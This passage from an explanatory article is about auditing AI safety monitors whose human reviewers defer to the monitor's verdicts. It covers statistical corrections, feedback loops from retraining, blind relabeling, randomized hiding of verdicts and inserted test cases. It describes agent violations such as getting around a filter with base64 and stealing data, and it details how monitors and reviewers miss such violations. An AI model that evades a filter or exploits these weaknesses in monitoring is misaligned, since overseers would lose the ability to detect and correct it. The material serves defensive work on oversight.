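| Fresh reviewer, d = 0 | 50.7% | 94.7% | 0.7% |
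| Fresh reviewer, d = 0.5 | 78.5% | 97.3% | 3.9% |
| Fresh reviewer, d = 0.9 | 96.1% | 99.5% | 5.3% |
| Tired reviewer, d = 0 | 44.8% | 93.6% | −1.9% |

Most of the error comes from the specificity estimate. The monitor flags 5 percent of harmless transcripts, but at a deference rate of 0.5 the estimate from the labels is 2.7 percent. The correction therefore subtracts too few false alarms and counts the rest as violations. As deference approaches 1, the corrected rate approaches the raw flag rate. The tired reviewer's labels have the opposite effect and produce an impossible rate, so the team can at least see that something is wrong, whereas the 3.9 percent produced by deferential labels looks plausible.

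Pinterest faces the same sensitivity to false alarms every day when it uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the company normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones gets too large.

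Under this rule, the monitor in the worked example needs correcting, because its false-alarm rate is nearly 90 percent of its flag rate. But if the labels come from reviewers who defer 90 percent of the time, the measured ratio falls to 9.6 percent, just under the cutoff. Copied verdicts also close the gap between the model and the humans, so neither condition would trigger the correction.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the violation rate changes. Even if a monitor's real sensitivity and specificity do stay the same, the values measured against imperfect labels can change. Measured against the fresh reviewer's blind labels, the example monitor's sensitivity is 51 percent when 5 percent of transcripts contain violations but only 25 percent when 1 percent do, because the reviewer's false alarms make up a larger share of the labeled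 violations at the lower rate.

Even with correct labels, a corrected estimate of the violation rate can be less precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues found that no judge they evaluated was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise. By their formula, if 1 percent of cases are violations, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need just over 99 percent on both. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reports a similar limit for statistical tests of a model's failure rate.

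### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human labels with many AI verdicts, but it doesn't estimate the AI's sensitivity and specificity. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (average verdict on unlabeled cases) + average of (label − λ × verdict) on labeled cases

Human labels and AI verdicts are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how much weight the AI verdicts get. With λ = 1, the estimate is the AI's flag rate plus the average of the human label minus the AI verdict. If the labels are right, the estimate is unbiased even when the AI verdicts are biased.

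Suppose the team labels 10,000 transcripts from the new traffic and has far more unlabeled ones. The labeled set contains 100 violations. The monitor misses 30 of them, each with a difference of +1, and raises 495 false alarms, each with a difference of −1. The correction is therefore −465/10,000, or −4.65 percentage points, which brings the flag rate of 5.65 percent down to the true 1 percent. (Labels from the older set, in which 5 percent of transcripts were violations, would have given 2.4 percent even if all of them were correct. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem.)

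When a reviewer copies a verdict, the difference is zero. The table assumes that reviewers are always right when they don't defer.

| Deference rate | Correction (percentage points) | Estimated violation rate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.65 | 1.0% | ±0.44 |
| 0.5 | −2.33 | 3.3% | ±0.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 5.2% | ±0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.65% | 0 |

The margin of error depends on how much the differences between reviewers' labels and the AI's verdicts vary. When reviewers copy the verdicts, more of these differences become zero, so the margin shrinks. At a deference rate of 0.9, the team would report a violation rate between about 5.0 and 5.3 percent when the true rate is 1 percent.

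Researchers often tune λ to make the margin as small as possible. With correct labels, the best value is about 0.12, so the estimate almost ignores this rather poor monitor. At a deference rate of 0.9, the best value is 0.91. With tuning, the margin grows from 0.19 points with no deference to 0.24 at a rate of 0.5, then shrinks to 0.14 at 0.9 and to zero when reviewers copy every verdict. Tuning leaves the expected estimate just as wrong, since λ affects only its precision.

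*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tested a closely related method on simulated data with errors in the human labels. Two simulated coders labeled about a tenth of 50,000 items, and the method used their labels to correct a classifier and estimate how the true label varied with another characteristic of the items. In three scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times, the 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value. Combining the two coders' labels by majority vote did not help, because both tended to err on the same difficult items.

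Estimates of the overall violation rate were more reliable in the same simulations. With the coders' combined labels, the intervals contained the true rate between 43 and 82 percent of the time. However, these coders never copied the classifier, and their false positives and false negatives nearly balanced. Copied verdicts would consistently push the estimated rate toward the classifier's.

The simulations also included a repair in which an adjudicator relabels a random subset of the human-labeled items, including some on which the coders agree, and a second correction uses those decisions to fix the first. This brought coverage back to about 95 percent, but Chew and Williams note that the result inherits any bias of the adjudicator. An adjudicator who sees the monitor's verdict could reintroduce errors copied from the monitor.

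### Assuming less about the monitor

Some methods need only limits on how bad the monitor might be. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without some outside information about accuracy, AI verdicts alone can't rule out any violation rate from 0 to 100 percent. If sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity at least *b*, the violation rate must lie in the range

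(flag rate + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ θ ≤ flag rate / *a*

with limits of 0 and 1. For the new traffic, the monitor's true accuracy gives a range of 0.7 to 8.1 percent. That is wide, but it contains the true 1 percent. If the team instead takes *a* and *b* from labels with a deference rate of 0.5, the range is 3.0 to 7.2 percent, which excludes the truth.

A cautious team could choose weaker limits, such as a sensitivity of at least 50 percent and a specificity of at least 94 percent. The range would then be 0 to 11.3 percent, which reflects the team's uncertainty but isn't very useful. The team would also still need a reason to believe the limits that doesn't come from the corrupted labels.

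*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within set ranges. This can make estimates more accurate when human labels are scarce, but the method normally derives the ranges from those same labels. In the worked example, with a deference rate of 0.5, it would restrict the monitor's false-alarm rate to between 2.5 and 2.9 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. The method also allows ranges from another source, which would make it more useful here.

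Another option is to do without trusted labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine at least three imperfect sources, such as different language models. The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent once it accounts for the true answer and for features of the text, such as its difficulty. A monitor and a reviewer who copies its verdicts violate this assumption, because they share errors that the difficulty of the text doesn't explain. The method could easily treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

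### Training the monitor on its own mistakes

Many labeling systems feed people's decisions back into the model. In *CALICO* (2026), experts comment on a model's draft labels, and the software condenses their comments into rules and adds these to the model's prompt once a user approves them. This can fix errors the experts notice, but an error they accept produces no correction. If a team also reuses accepted labels as examples or training data, the model learns to repeat the error.

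If reviewers defer often enough, retraining can reproduce the monitor's mistakes. Suppose the monitor gives all transcripts of one kind the same verdict, the team has many labels for each kind, and the retrained monitor learns whichever label is more common. In the earlier example, fresh reviewers who defer half the time apply the violation label to 51 percent of wrongly flagged harmless transcripts, but to only 45 percent of wrongly cleared violations. The new monitor therefore learns both mistakes again, however often the team repeats the process.

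At a deference rate of 0.4, the two figures are 41 and 54 percent, and a single round of retraining fixes both mistakes. Retraining stops fixing misses at a deference rate of about 0.44 and false alarms at about 0.49. But if the team trains only on reviewed flags and treats everything else as harmless, the misses remain even when reviewers never defer.

The result also depends on how the monitor learns. A monitor that reproduced the proportions in its labels, instead of choosing the more common label, would keep improving at a deference rate of 0.5. After one round of retraining, it would flag 45 percent of the violations it originally missed, and after two rounds, 68 percent.

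Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this difference in models repeatedly retrained on a mix of human labels and the models' own outputs. If a share *d* of the labels added each round comes from the model and the rest from humans, and training shifts a model's bias by at most δ from that of its data, the total shift can never exceed δ/(1 − *d*). This limit is 2δ when *d* is 0.5 and 10δ when it is 0.9. Models that reproduced the proportions in their training data tended to have a small δ and stay stable. In one experiment, though, a system that labels people's roles in photographs became more gender-biased over time.

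The limit assumes the human labels stay independent of the model. When reviewers see verdicts, a team can't tell which labels are independent, so it can't calculate *m*.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated a more direct feedback loop in medicine in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care is terminally ill. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the death enters the training data as a correct prediction. They found that with repeated updates, a model could end up predicting its own earlier outputs instead of the outcomes that doctors care about, and that a range of standard learning techniques did not prevent this.

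An earlier simulation by Adam (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used real intensive-care records and varied how much clinicians trusted the model. Once the feedback loop had started, the area under the curve, a common summary of accuracy, was misleading, and the false-alarm rate was a more reliable sign of the problem. Models that learned continuously from new cases deteriorated more than models refitted on all the data.

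Retraining on assisted decisions can also help. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) shows in theory that repeated retraining improves a model as long as people improve on its suggestions, and degrades it if they tend to make those suggestions worse. Either process can settle at a stable point, and a company that compares its model only with human decisions can't tell whether that point is good.

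They then recruited 1,408 people to solve puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a knapsack with a weight limit. With suggestions from a model that achieved 72 percent of the best possible value, people reached 89 percent. With a 92 percent model, they reached 93 percent. This suggests that a company could start with a weak model and improve it to about 92 percent through retraining. But the experiment had only one round, and the researchers trained the models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers. Participants could also see the value of their own solution next to the AI's, while people who review transcripts don't get a score like this.

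Experiments that follow real reviewers through several rounds of retraining are scarce, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of deference. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) comes fairly close. It describes an image-labeling tool that retrains its model after every five images. In one test, the share of the model's suggestions that people accepted unchanged rose from 0 percent in the first round to 77 percent by the twentieth, and people spent less time on each image. The model probably improved, since it began with no training on the task. But growing deference would also have led people to accept more suggestions and work faster, so the acceptance rate can't show how much of the rise came from each.

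## Relabeling without the verdict as an audit

A label that a reviewer copied from the monitor looks the same in the records as one they worked out alone. To find out how much reviewers copied, a team can have people relabel a sample of cases without seeing the monitor's verdict and compare the new labels with the original ones.

The team draws cases at random from both flagged and cleared traffic. It removes the monitor's score, verdict and explanation, along with the first reviewer's label, and shuffles the cases together. Rested reviewers who are new to the cases then label them from the transcripts alone.

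Shuffling matters because a reviewer who gets only flagged cases knows the verdict on every one, even if the screen doesn't show it. The mix also affects how often reviewers expect a violation. In the worked example of 10,000 transcripts, 42 percent of flagged cases are violations, compared with 1.6 percent of cleared ones. Because of the prevalence effect, the two sets of labels should come from similar mixes of cases.

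The first reviewer's label can influence later reviewers as much as the monitor's verdict can. In the summary-rating data that Narayanan analyzed, three experts scored the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the rise may come from experts correcting real mistakes, but their second scores are no longer independent.

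Courts have used the same procedure to check document searches. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often decides which ones lawyers never need to read. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois told parties that used such software to draw 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that people had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then had to mark all 3,000 as relevant or irrelevant without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it before.

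The parties used the results to estimate recall, the lawyers' term for sensitivity. The court considered recall of 70 to 80 percent consistent with a good review, but told the parties to check whether the missed documents were new and important or merely duplicates. A monitoring team should probably check its misses the same way, since missing one trivial workaround ten times matters less than missing ten different ways of stealing data.

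AI researchers sometimes use a smaller version of this audit. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used an AI judge to classify 32,340 replies that models gave after a user challenged them. One expert labeled 320 of the replies, and a second expert labeled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The two experts agreed on 77.5 percent of labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Kappa for whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between the judge and the first expert. Without the second expert's labels, the researchers might have attributed the low agreement to the judge, when people also find this distinction hard to draw.

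### Hiding verdicts at random

If blind labels differ from the original assisted labels, deference is only one possible reason. The new reviewers may be stricter or less tired, or may have had more time.

Suppose the original reviewers in the worked example deferred half the time and were also tired, so that they recognized only 60 percent of violations when they judged for themselves. They would confirm 63 percent of flags, while fresh reviewers who didn't see the verdicts would confirm 39 percent. The formula in the next part would then give a deference rate of 0.40, which is too low because fatigue led the original reviewers to reject some correct flags. On cleared cases, fatigue and deference both reduce the number of violations reviewers report, so the same comparison would give 0.57, which is too high.

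In a stronger version of the audit, the software randomly decides whether to show the reviewer the verdict as each case enters the review queue during normal work. The monitor still runs on every case, and the software stores every verdict. For live alarms, the software can reveal a hidden verdict once the reviewer has saved a label, so that a real attack doesn't go unanswered.

Random assignment gives the two groups about the same share of violations and the same mix of easy and hard cases. The same people label both groups, at the same hours and equally tired. Any gap between the groups that is too large for chance to explain must therefore come from showing the verdict. The team has to keep each case in its assigned group even if a reviewer later finds the hidden verdict elsewhere, because moving cases would make the groups different again.

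The hidden group also gives the team a steady supply of blind labels for calibrating the monitor. These labels still contain the reviewers' own errors, but in the worked example they give a far more accurate estimate of precision than labels with a deference rate of 0.5.

To look for fatigue, the team can also randomize the order of cases and compare the hidden-verdict labels from the start and end of each session. Randomizing whether the verdict is hidden doesn't reveal fatigue, because fatigue affects both groups equally.

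### Estimating deference without knowing the truth

Let *shown* be the share of flagged cases that reviewers label as violations when they see the verdict, and *hidden* the share when they don't. A reviewer who sees a flag adopts it with probability *d* and otherwise judges the case as they would have alone, so

shown = d + (1 − d) × hidden

and therefore

d = (shown − hidden) / (1 − hidden)

In the worked example with a deference rate of 0.5, this gives

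d = (0.697 − 0.393) / (1 − 0.393) = 0.304 / 0.607 = 0.50

The estimate doesn't require knowing which cases were really violations. Reviewers' mistakes affect *hidden*, but they affect *shown* in the same way whenever reviewers judge for themselves, so the estimate is correct even if the reviewers are not very good.

A reviewer who adopts a clearance labels the case harmless, so for cleared cases the formula becomes

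d = (hidden − shown) / hidden

The team should estimate the two rates separately, because reviewers may defer much more to clearances than to flags.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind that a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran on real decisions. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or to release people on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. An algorithm made a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset. The published counts are enough to calculate *d*.

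| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge agreed, recommendation hidden | Judge agreed, recommendation shown | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 0.15 |
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) | 0.23 |

Even with about 1,900 cases, these estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for cash bail runs from about 0.02 to 0.26, and the one for signature bonds includes zero. The judge deferred far less than the crowdworkers in the MIT experiment seem to have, perhaps because experienced judges trust their own view of a defendant, or because this algorithm considered only age and criminal history.

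Economists call the formula the persuasion rate and use it to measure how many people a political advertisement or news channel persuades. Jun and Lee (2025) show in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the formula is exact only if the message never pushes anyone the other way. Otherwise, it gives a lower bound.

Reviewers who are tired of false alarms might well reject some cases that they would have confirmed without seeing the flag. If seeing the flag turned half of would-be rejections into confirmations and a fifth of would-be confirmations into rejections, the formula would give 0.37 instead of 0.50. A low estimate can therefore mean that reviewers ignore the verdict, or that some copy it while others resist it. Separate estimates for each reviewer would help distinguish these explanations.

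### How many cases the audit needs

Detecting deference to flags takes far fewer cases than detecting deference to clearances. The table shows how many cases are needed in each group of the worked example for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the 5 percent level, when the true deference rate is 0.5.

| | Flagged cases | Cleared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled violations, verdict hidden | 39.3% | 3.4% |
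| Labeled violations, verdict shown | 69.7% | 1.7% |
| Cases per group to detect the gap | about 40 | about 1,330 |
| Cases per group to estimate d to within 0.1 | about 280 | about 8,200 |

At five minutes per transcript, reviewers could label both groups of flagged cases in about seven hours, while the cleared cases would take more than 220. Reviewers would have done most of the work on flagged cases anyway, but few teams routinely review cleared cases, so a team is likely to check for deference only among flagged ones. However, the monitor's misses stay hidden when reviewers defer to its clearances, and that deference is harder to find.

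Even an audit with 1,330 cases per group may provide little information about misses. More than half of the violations that fresh reviewers report among cleared cases are false alarms, so much of the gap between the groups comes from false alarms that the verdict prevented. If reviewers never raised false alarms, the gap would consist entirely of hidden misses, but the audit would need about 3,160 cases per group to detect it.

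Teams can reduce the number by sampling more heavily from cases that the monitor only just cleared. If blind reviewers would label 10 percent of those cases violations, about 435 per group would be enough. The result would apply only to near misses, however, and reviewers may trust a score of 5 out of 100 more than a score of 55. (Inserted cases with known answers offer another way around the rarity of misses.)

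Comparing overall agreement needs no separate samples of flagged and cleared cases, but it can make heavy deference look trivial. In the worked example, blind reviewers agree with the monitor on 91.8 percent of all cases, while reviewers who defer half the time agree on 95.9 percent. That 4.1-point difference means deference has removed half of the disagreements, because blind reviewers disagree with the monitor on only 8.2 percent of cases.

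This may be what happened in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, where agreement fell only slightly when two annotators stopped seeing a model's labels. The researchers had given the annotators no definitions for the 24 emotion and sentiment labels and asked for intuitive judgments, so the model's labels could easily have influenced them. Since blind labeling was also slower, the researchers went back to showing the model's labels.

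That choice is reasonable for a team that wants labels quickly, but harder to defend if the labels will also be used to measure how well the model agrees with people. If agreement with the model fell from 80 to 75 percent when people relabeled without seeing its verdicts, for example, the deference rate would be 0.20. The model's published agreement with the two annotators was 0.82 and 0.80, on a measure that counts only labels at least one side applied, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.79. Copying the model's labels would produce that pattern, but so would a model whose judgments happened to fall between those of the two annotators.

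### Why a second check is weaker than a new label

Many teams check quality by showing a second reviewer the existing label and asking whether it is right. This takes less effort than labeling from scratch, but a label can pass many such checks and still be wrong. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that decides how much checking each label needs, works out when this happens.

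Inspecting a label means having another person or model pass or fail it, while relabeling means having someone supply a new label that the system then compares with the old one. A label that keeps passing inspection may be correct, or it may be wrong and pass because all the inspectors share a bias, such as preferring longer answers or trusting the same misleading explanation.

In their model, the chance that a check supports the existing label is σ(*w* + *b*) if the label is correct and σ(−*w* + *b*) if it is wrong. Here *w* is how well the check detects the truth, *b* is how strongly the shared bias favors the label (zero if there is none), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If *b* is twice *w*, a check is as likely to support a wrong label with the bias as a correct label without it, because −*w* + 2*w* = *w*.

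Take an inspection with a *w* of 1 and a bias of 2, and a relabeling with a *w* of 1.5 that the bias affects less, with a *b* of 0.5. (These values are invented.)

| | Chance of passing inspection | Chance that a new label agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no shared bias | 73% | 82% |
| Wrong label, shared bias | 73% | 27% |

Suppose a team starts out 70 percent sure that the label is correct and puts the chance of a shared bias at 30 percent. After enough inspectors pass the label, only two possibilities remain. Either the label is correct and the inspectors share no bias, or the label is wrong and they do. The team's confidence then settles at about 84 percent, however many more inspectors it asks. A team that treated every pass as independent evidence would become almost certain, even if the label were wrong. A single new label that disagreed would lower the 84 percent to about 58.

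Relabeling helps only if the shared bias affects it more or less than it affects inspection, relative to how well each detects the truth. The new label is informative because the monitor's verdict and explanation are hidden from the relabeler, who might otherwise be just as biased as an inspector.

Yang and colleagues tested language models as reviewers and showed how relabeling can introduce an error. Each model checked a factual claim after reading a background account that could be misleading. One claim said that *The Hobbit* had not come out on September 21, 1937. The initial label correctly called this false, but the account gave the date as September 22. The inspecting and relabeling models both followed the account, so the system replaced the right label with a wrong one. It recovered only because it then consulted another model that hadn't seen the account and looked up the date itself.

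They also found a case where inspection was nearly worthless. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between AI answers, follow-up judgments supported the initial choice 68.8 percent of the time when it was right and 68.5 percent when it was wrong. On another dataset, follow-up judgments did help identify wrong labels, since support was 17 points higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, but the replacement labels contained more errors overall than the originals. A disagreement between a blind label and an assisted one is therefore a reason to investigate, and a team shouldn't automatically overwrite the older label.

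### What a gap can and cannot establish

Randomizing shows that the verdict changed the labels, but not whether it made them worse. A flag may direct a reviewer to a command they would have overlooked. A clearance may lead them to skim, even if they don't copy the verdict.

The reviewer described earlier never defers but skims cleared transcripts, and the formula still gives a deference rate of 0.69 for cleared cases. Seeing the verdict leads this reviewer to raise about 171 fewer false alarms and miss 45 more violations. That could count as an improvement in accuracy, but in calibration the 45 missed violations make the monitor look more sensitive than it is, as copying the verdict would.

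To tell whether showing the verdicts makes labels better or worse, the team needs more reliable labels for at least some cases, such as those from an investigator who has server logs and also doesn't know the verdict. In the worked example with a deference rate of 0.5, showing the verdicts leads reviewers to confirm about 250 more flags, and about 233 of those are harmless. An investigator who examined a few dozen flagged cases from each group would see that nearly all the extra confirmations were mistakes.

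With reliable answers, the team could also check whether verdicts make reviewers better at telling violations from harmless cases (a higher d′) or just more willing to call something a violation (a lower criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this approach to compare interfaces that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" ones, which offer evidence for people to weigh. Recommendations made people more willing to give a positive answer but no better at telling cases apart. Only the people who received recommendations changed their criterion as the task went on.

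Such changes are also a problem for randomized hiding, because what a reviewer saw yesterday may affect their judgment today. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed this. They show that randomizing case by case gives biased results when people gradually come to rely on an algorithm or learn to ignore it.

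In their simplest model of growing reliance, a recommendation's effect increases with the share of recent cases in which the person saw one. Suppose the deference rate starts at 0.2 and would reach 0.5 if reviewers saw every verdict. An audit that hides half of the verdicts would find a rate of about 0.35, because hiding them weakens the habit the audit is meant to measure. Hiding only a tenth would give about 0.47. Hiding a small share of verdicts for months is therefore likely to measure deference in normal work more accurately than hiding half of them in a short trial, although it takes longer to collect enough cases.

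The labels in the hidden group may change as well. Reviewers who usually rely on the monitor may lose practice, and those who notice the missing verdict may suspect a test and read more carefully.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always see the algorithm's advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. The people who lose the advice show whether relying on it has weakened their own judgment. But a trial with five periods needs at least ten reviewers to have one on each schedule, and many more for useful estimates, so most monitoring teams couldn't run one.

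Using a different group of people for the blind labels brings back the problem that randomizing solves. For example, the crowdworkers who disagreed with Narayanan's AI judge weren't answering at random, because each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the rest of the panel. But the experts' ratings, which were much closer to the judge's, predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's did. A judge with 64 times as many parameters agreed far more with the experts, but its agreement with the crowd barely changed.

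The experts and the crowd seem to have measured different things. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowd's varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system. If a company's engineers produced the assisted labels and contractors produced the blind ones, a gap like this could easily look like deference. Having the engineers and contractors label some of the same cases blind would show how much of the gap comes from their different standards.

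AI models could serve as blind relabelers for the many cleared cases the audit needs. They don't get tired, and the team can be sure they haven't seen the verdict. But they may make the same mistakes as the monitor. If a relabeling model recognized only 20 percent of the 150 violations that the monitor missed in the worked example, it would find 30. Reviewers who deferred to the monitor half the time would find about 68, so the audit could make the reviewers' labels look worse than the relabeling model's.

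Adding more models helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

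9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Stronger models are now available and may make fewer errors, but a team would still need blind human labels to find out whether those errors overlap with its monitor's.

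## Inserting cases with known answers as an audit

Blind relabeling can show that reviewers copied the monitor, but not whether the monitor was right. Detecting deference to clearances this way also takes thousands of cleared cases, because so few of them are violations. A team can avoid both problems by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work.

### Making the cases

The known answers have to be based on something other than agreement. For example, someone may have staged the violation or checked server logs to confirm what the agent did. If the team took the answers from assisted labels, a reviewer who copied every AI verdict would get a perfect score.

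Obvious violations are the easiest cases to find a correct answer for, but they are also the easiest for reviewers to label, so a test made up of them overstates reviewers' accuracy. Evidence from outside the transcript can settle the answer in harder cases. In the base64 example, logs could prove that the agent got around the filter even if the transcript made it hard to notice.

The inserted cases should also resemble ordinary ones in length, format and type of task. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which the safety company Apollo Research injected synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to test a classifier. A team could test human reviewers the same way. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so a reviewer who catches them might still miss milder violations. The team needs to insert harmless cases too, because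 otherwise a reviewer who called everything a violation would score 100 percent.

Software then places the cases at random positions in each reviewer's queue and keeps them out of the calibration set. If 300 inserted violations were mistakenly included in the worked example of 10,000 transcripts, and the monitor had flagged all of them, it would appear to catch 650 of 800 violations (81 percent) instead of 350 of 500 (70 percent).

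### Threat images at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, a message immediately shows whether the threat was a projection.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. Screeners caught just under 90 percent of the projected threats in the early years and more later. But when the airport had people try to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage, screeners found only 79 percent of the items.

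Still, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching a smuggled item. So the scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats got through, and the same is probably true of reviewers' scores on inserted transcripts.

Some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and about a third of the images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one.

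But these flaws seem to explain little of the gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images. They estimate that the miss rate at that airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent if no threats were oddly aligned with the objects around them. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find.

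Scores may also rise because screeners recognize repeated images. The airport in the four-year study used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 objects from four angles, and the average screener saw about 690 projections a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from recognizing old images and how much from real improvement.

A well-hidden violation in a transcript might be a command whose result the agent never mentions again. The transcript should look more natural if an agent carries out the whole task in a test environment than if the team pastes a violation into a finished transcript. If the team does edit transcripts, it should make similar edits to harmless ones, so that signs of editing don't reveal which ones contain violations.

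Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projection. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a transcript and immediately learns that it isn't a test might doubt the flag, so the team should give feedback only after the labels are final.

### Disguised evidence in a crime laboratory

Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that in 2015 Peter Stout, the head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, began giving analysts tests that looked like ordinary casework. A separate quality division invents the case details, prepares evidence such as blood samples, drugs and fired bullets, and submits it through the police property room. The center aims for tests to equal about 5 percent of each section's casework.

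*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 blind quality control cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. They recognized 51 as tests from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it.

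An analyst who spots a test and explains how they spotted it gets a Starbucks gift card, while a wrong guess costs $1. The reward encourages analysts to report tests they recognize, and the quality division uses their explanations to improve its disguises. But the reward also made analysts more alert to the program, and the count of 51 excludes any tests they recognized but didn't report.

Sometimes the "known" answer was wrong. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and it turned out that the quality staff had contaminated it. Errors like this matter most when reviewers are good. If 5 percent of a team's inserted "violations" are really harmless, a perfect reviewer will appear to miss 5 percent. The team should therefore recheck the known answer whenever a reviewer disagrees with it, and also recheck a random sample of the cases where they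 agree, because rechecking only disagreements would bias the results.

The word "satisfactory" can also be misleading. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners compared bullets and cartridge casings from 51 disguised test cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never gave a wrong answer, but identified only 69 percent of the matching pairs and ruled out only 26 percent of the nonmatching ones. They called the rest inconclusive, which the laboratory does not count as an error.

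That rule is defensible for firearms, since the laboratory made some cases hard on purpose and a damaged bullet may not carry enough information for a conclusion. But if reviewers could mark difficult transcripts "unclear" without penalty, they could keep a perfect record while catching few violations. A team should decide how to score those answers before the audit starts. Fingerprint examiners at the laboratory showed a similar imbalance. In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) found no false positives, but other errors were more common. Their data came from 376 prints in 144 test cases, according to CSAFE, a forensic statistics center.

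The Houston program also provides weak evidence that human examiners defer to one another. A second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's conclusions. Hundl and colleagues report that when the laboratory hid those conclusions in 40 cases, the two examiners reached different conclusions eight times. In the 51 disguised firearms cases, where the second examiner could usually see the first one's conclusions, Neuman and colleagues mention only one documented disagreement. The comparison is rough, because the cases differed and the formal policy on handling disagreements dates only from 2018.

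### Hidden questions in crowdsourced labeling

Teams that pay crowdworkers to label data often mix in test questions with known answers and drop people who fail too many. This works well against people who click at random, but the questions are often too easy to reveal deference. The same questions also tend to go to many workers, who can learn to recognize them.

In the MIT experiment, GPT-4's suggestions changed many labels but made no significant difference on test questions with near-unanimous answers. People who can answer a question easily have little reason to rely on a suggestion. A team that plants wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues did, should therefore include some that misapply a rule as well as some with obvious mistakes.

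### Varying the verdict

Suppose every inserted violation appears with a correct AI verdict, and a reviewer labels 95 percent of them violations. The reviewer may recognize 95 percent of violations without help, but someone who copies 90 percent of verdicts and recognizes only half of violations unaided would get the same score. To tell these reviewers apart, the team has to show some known violations with the wrong verdict.

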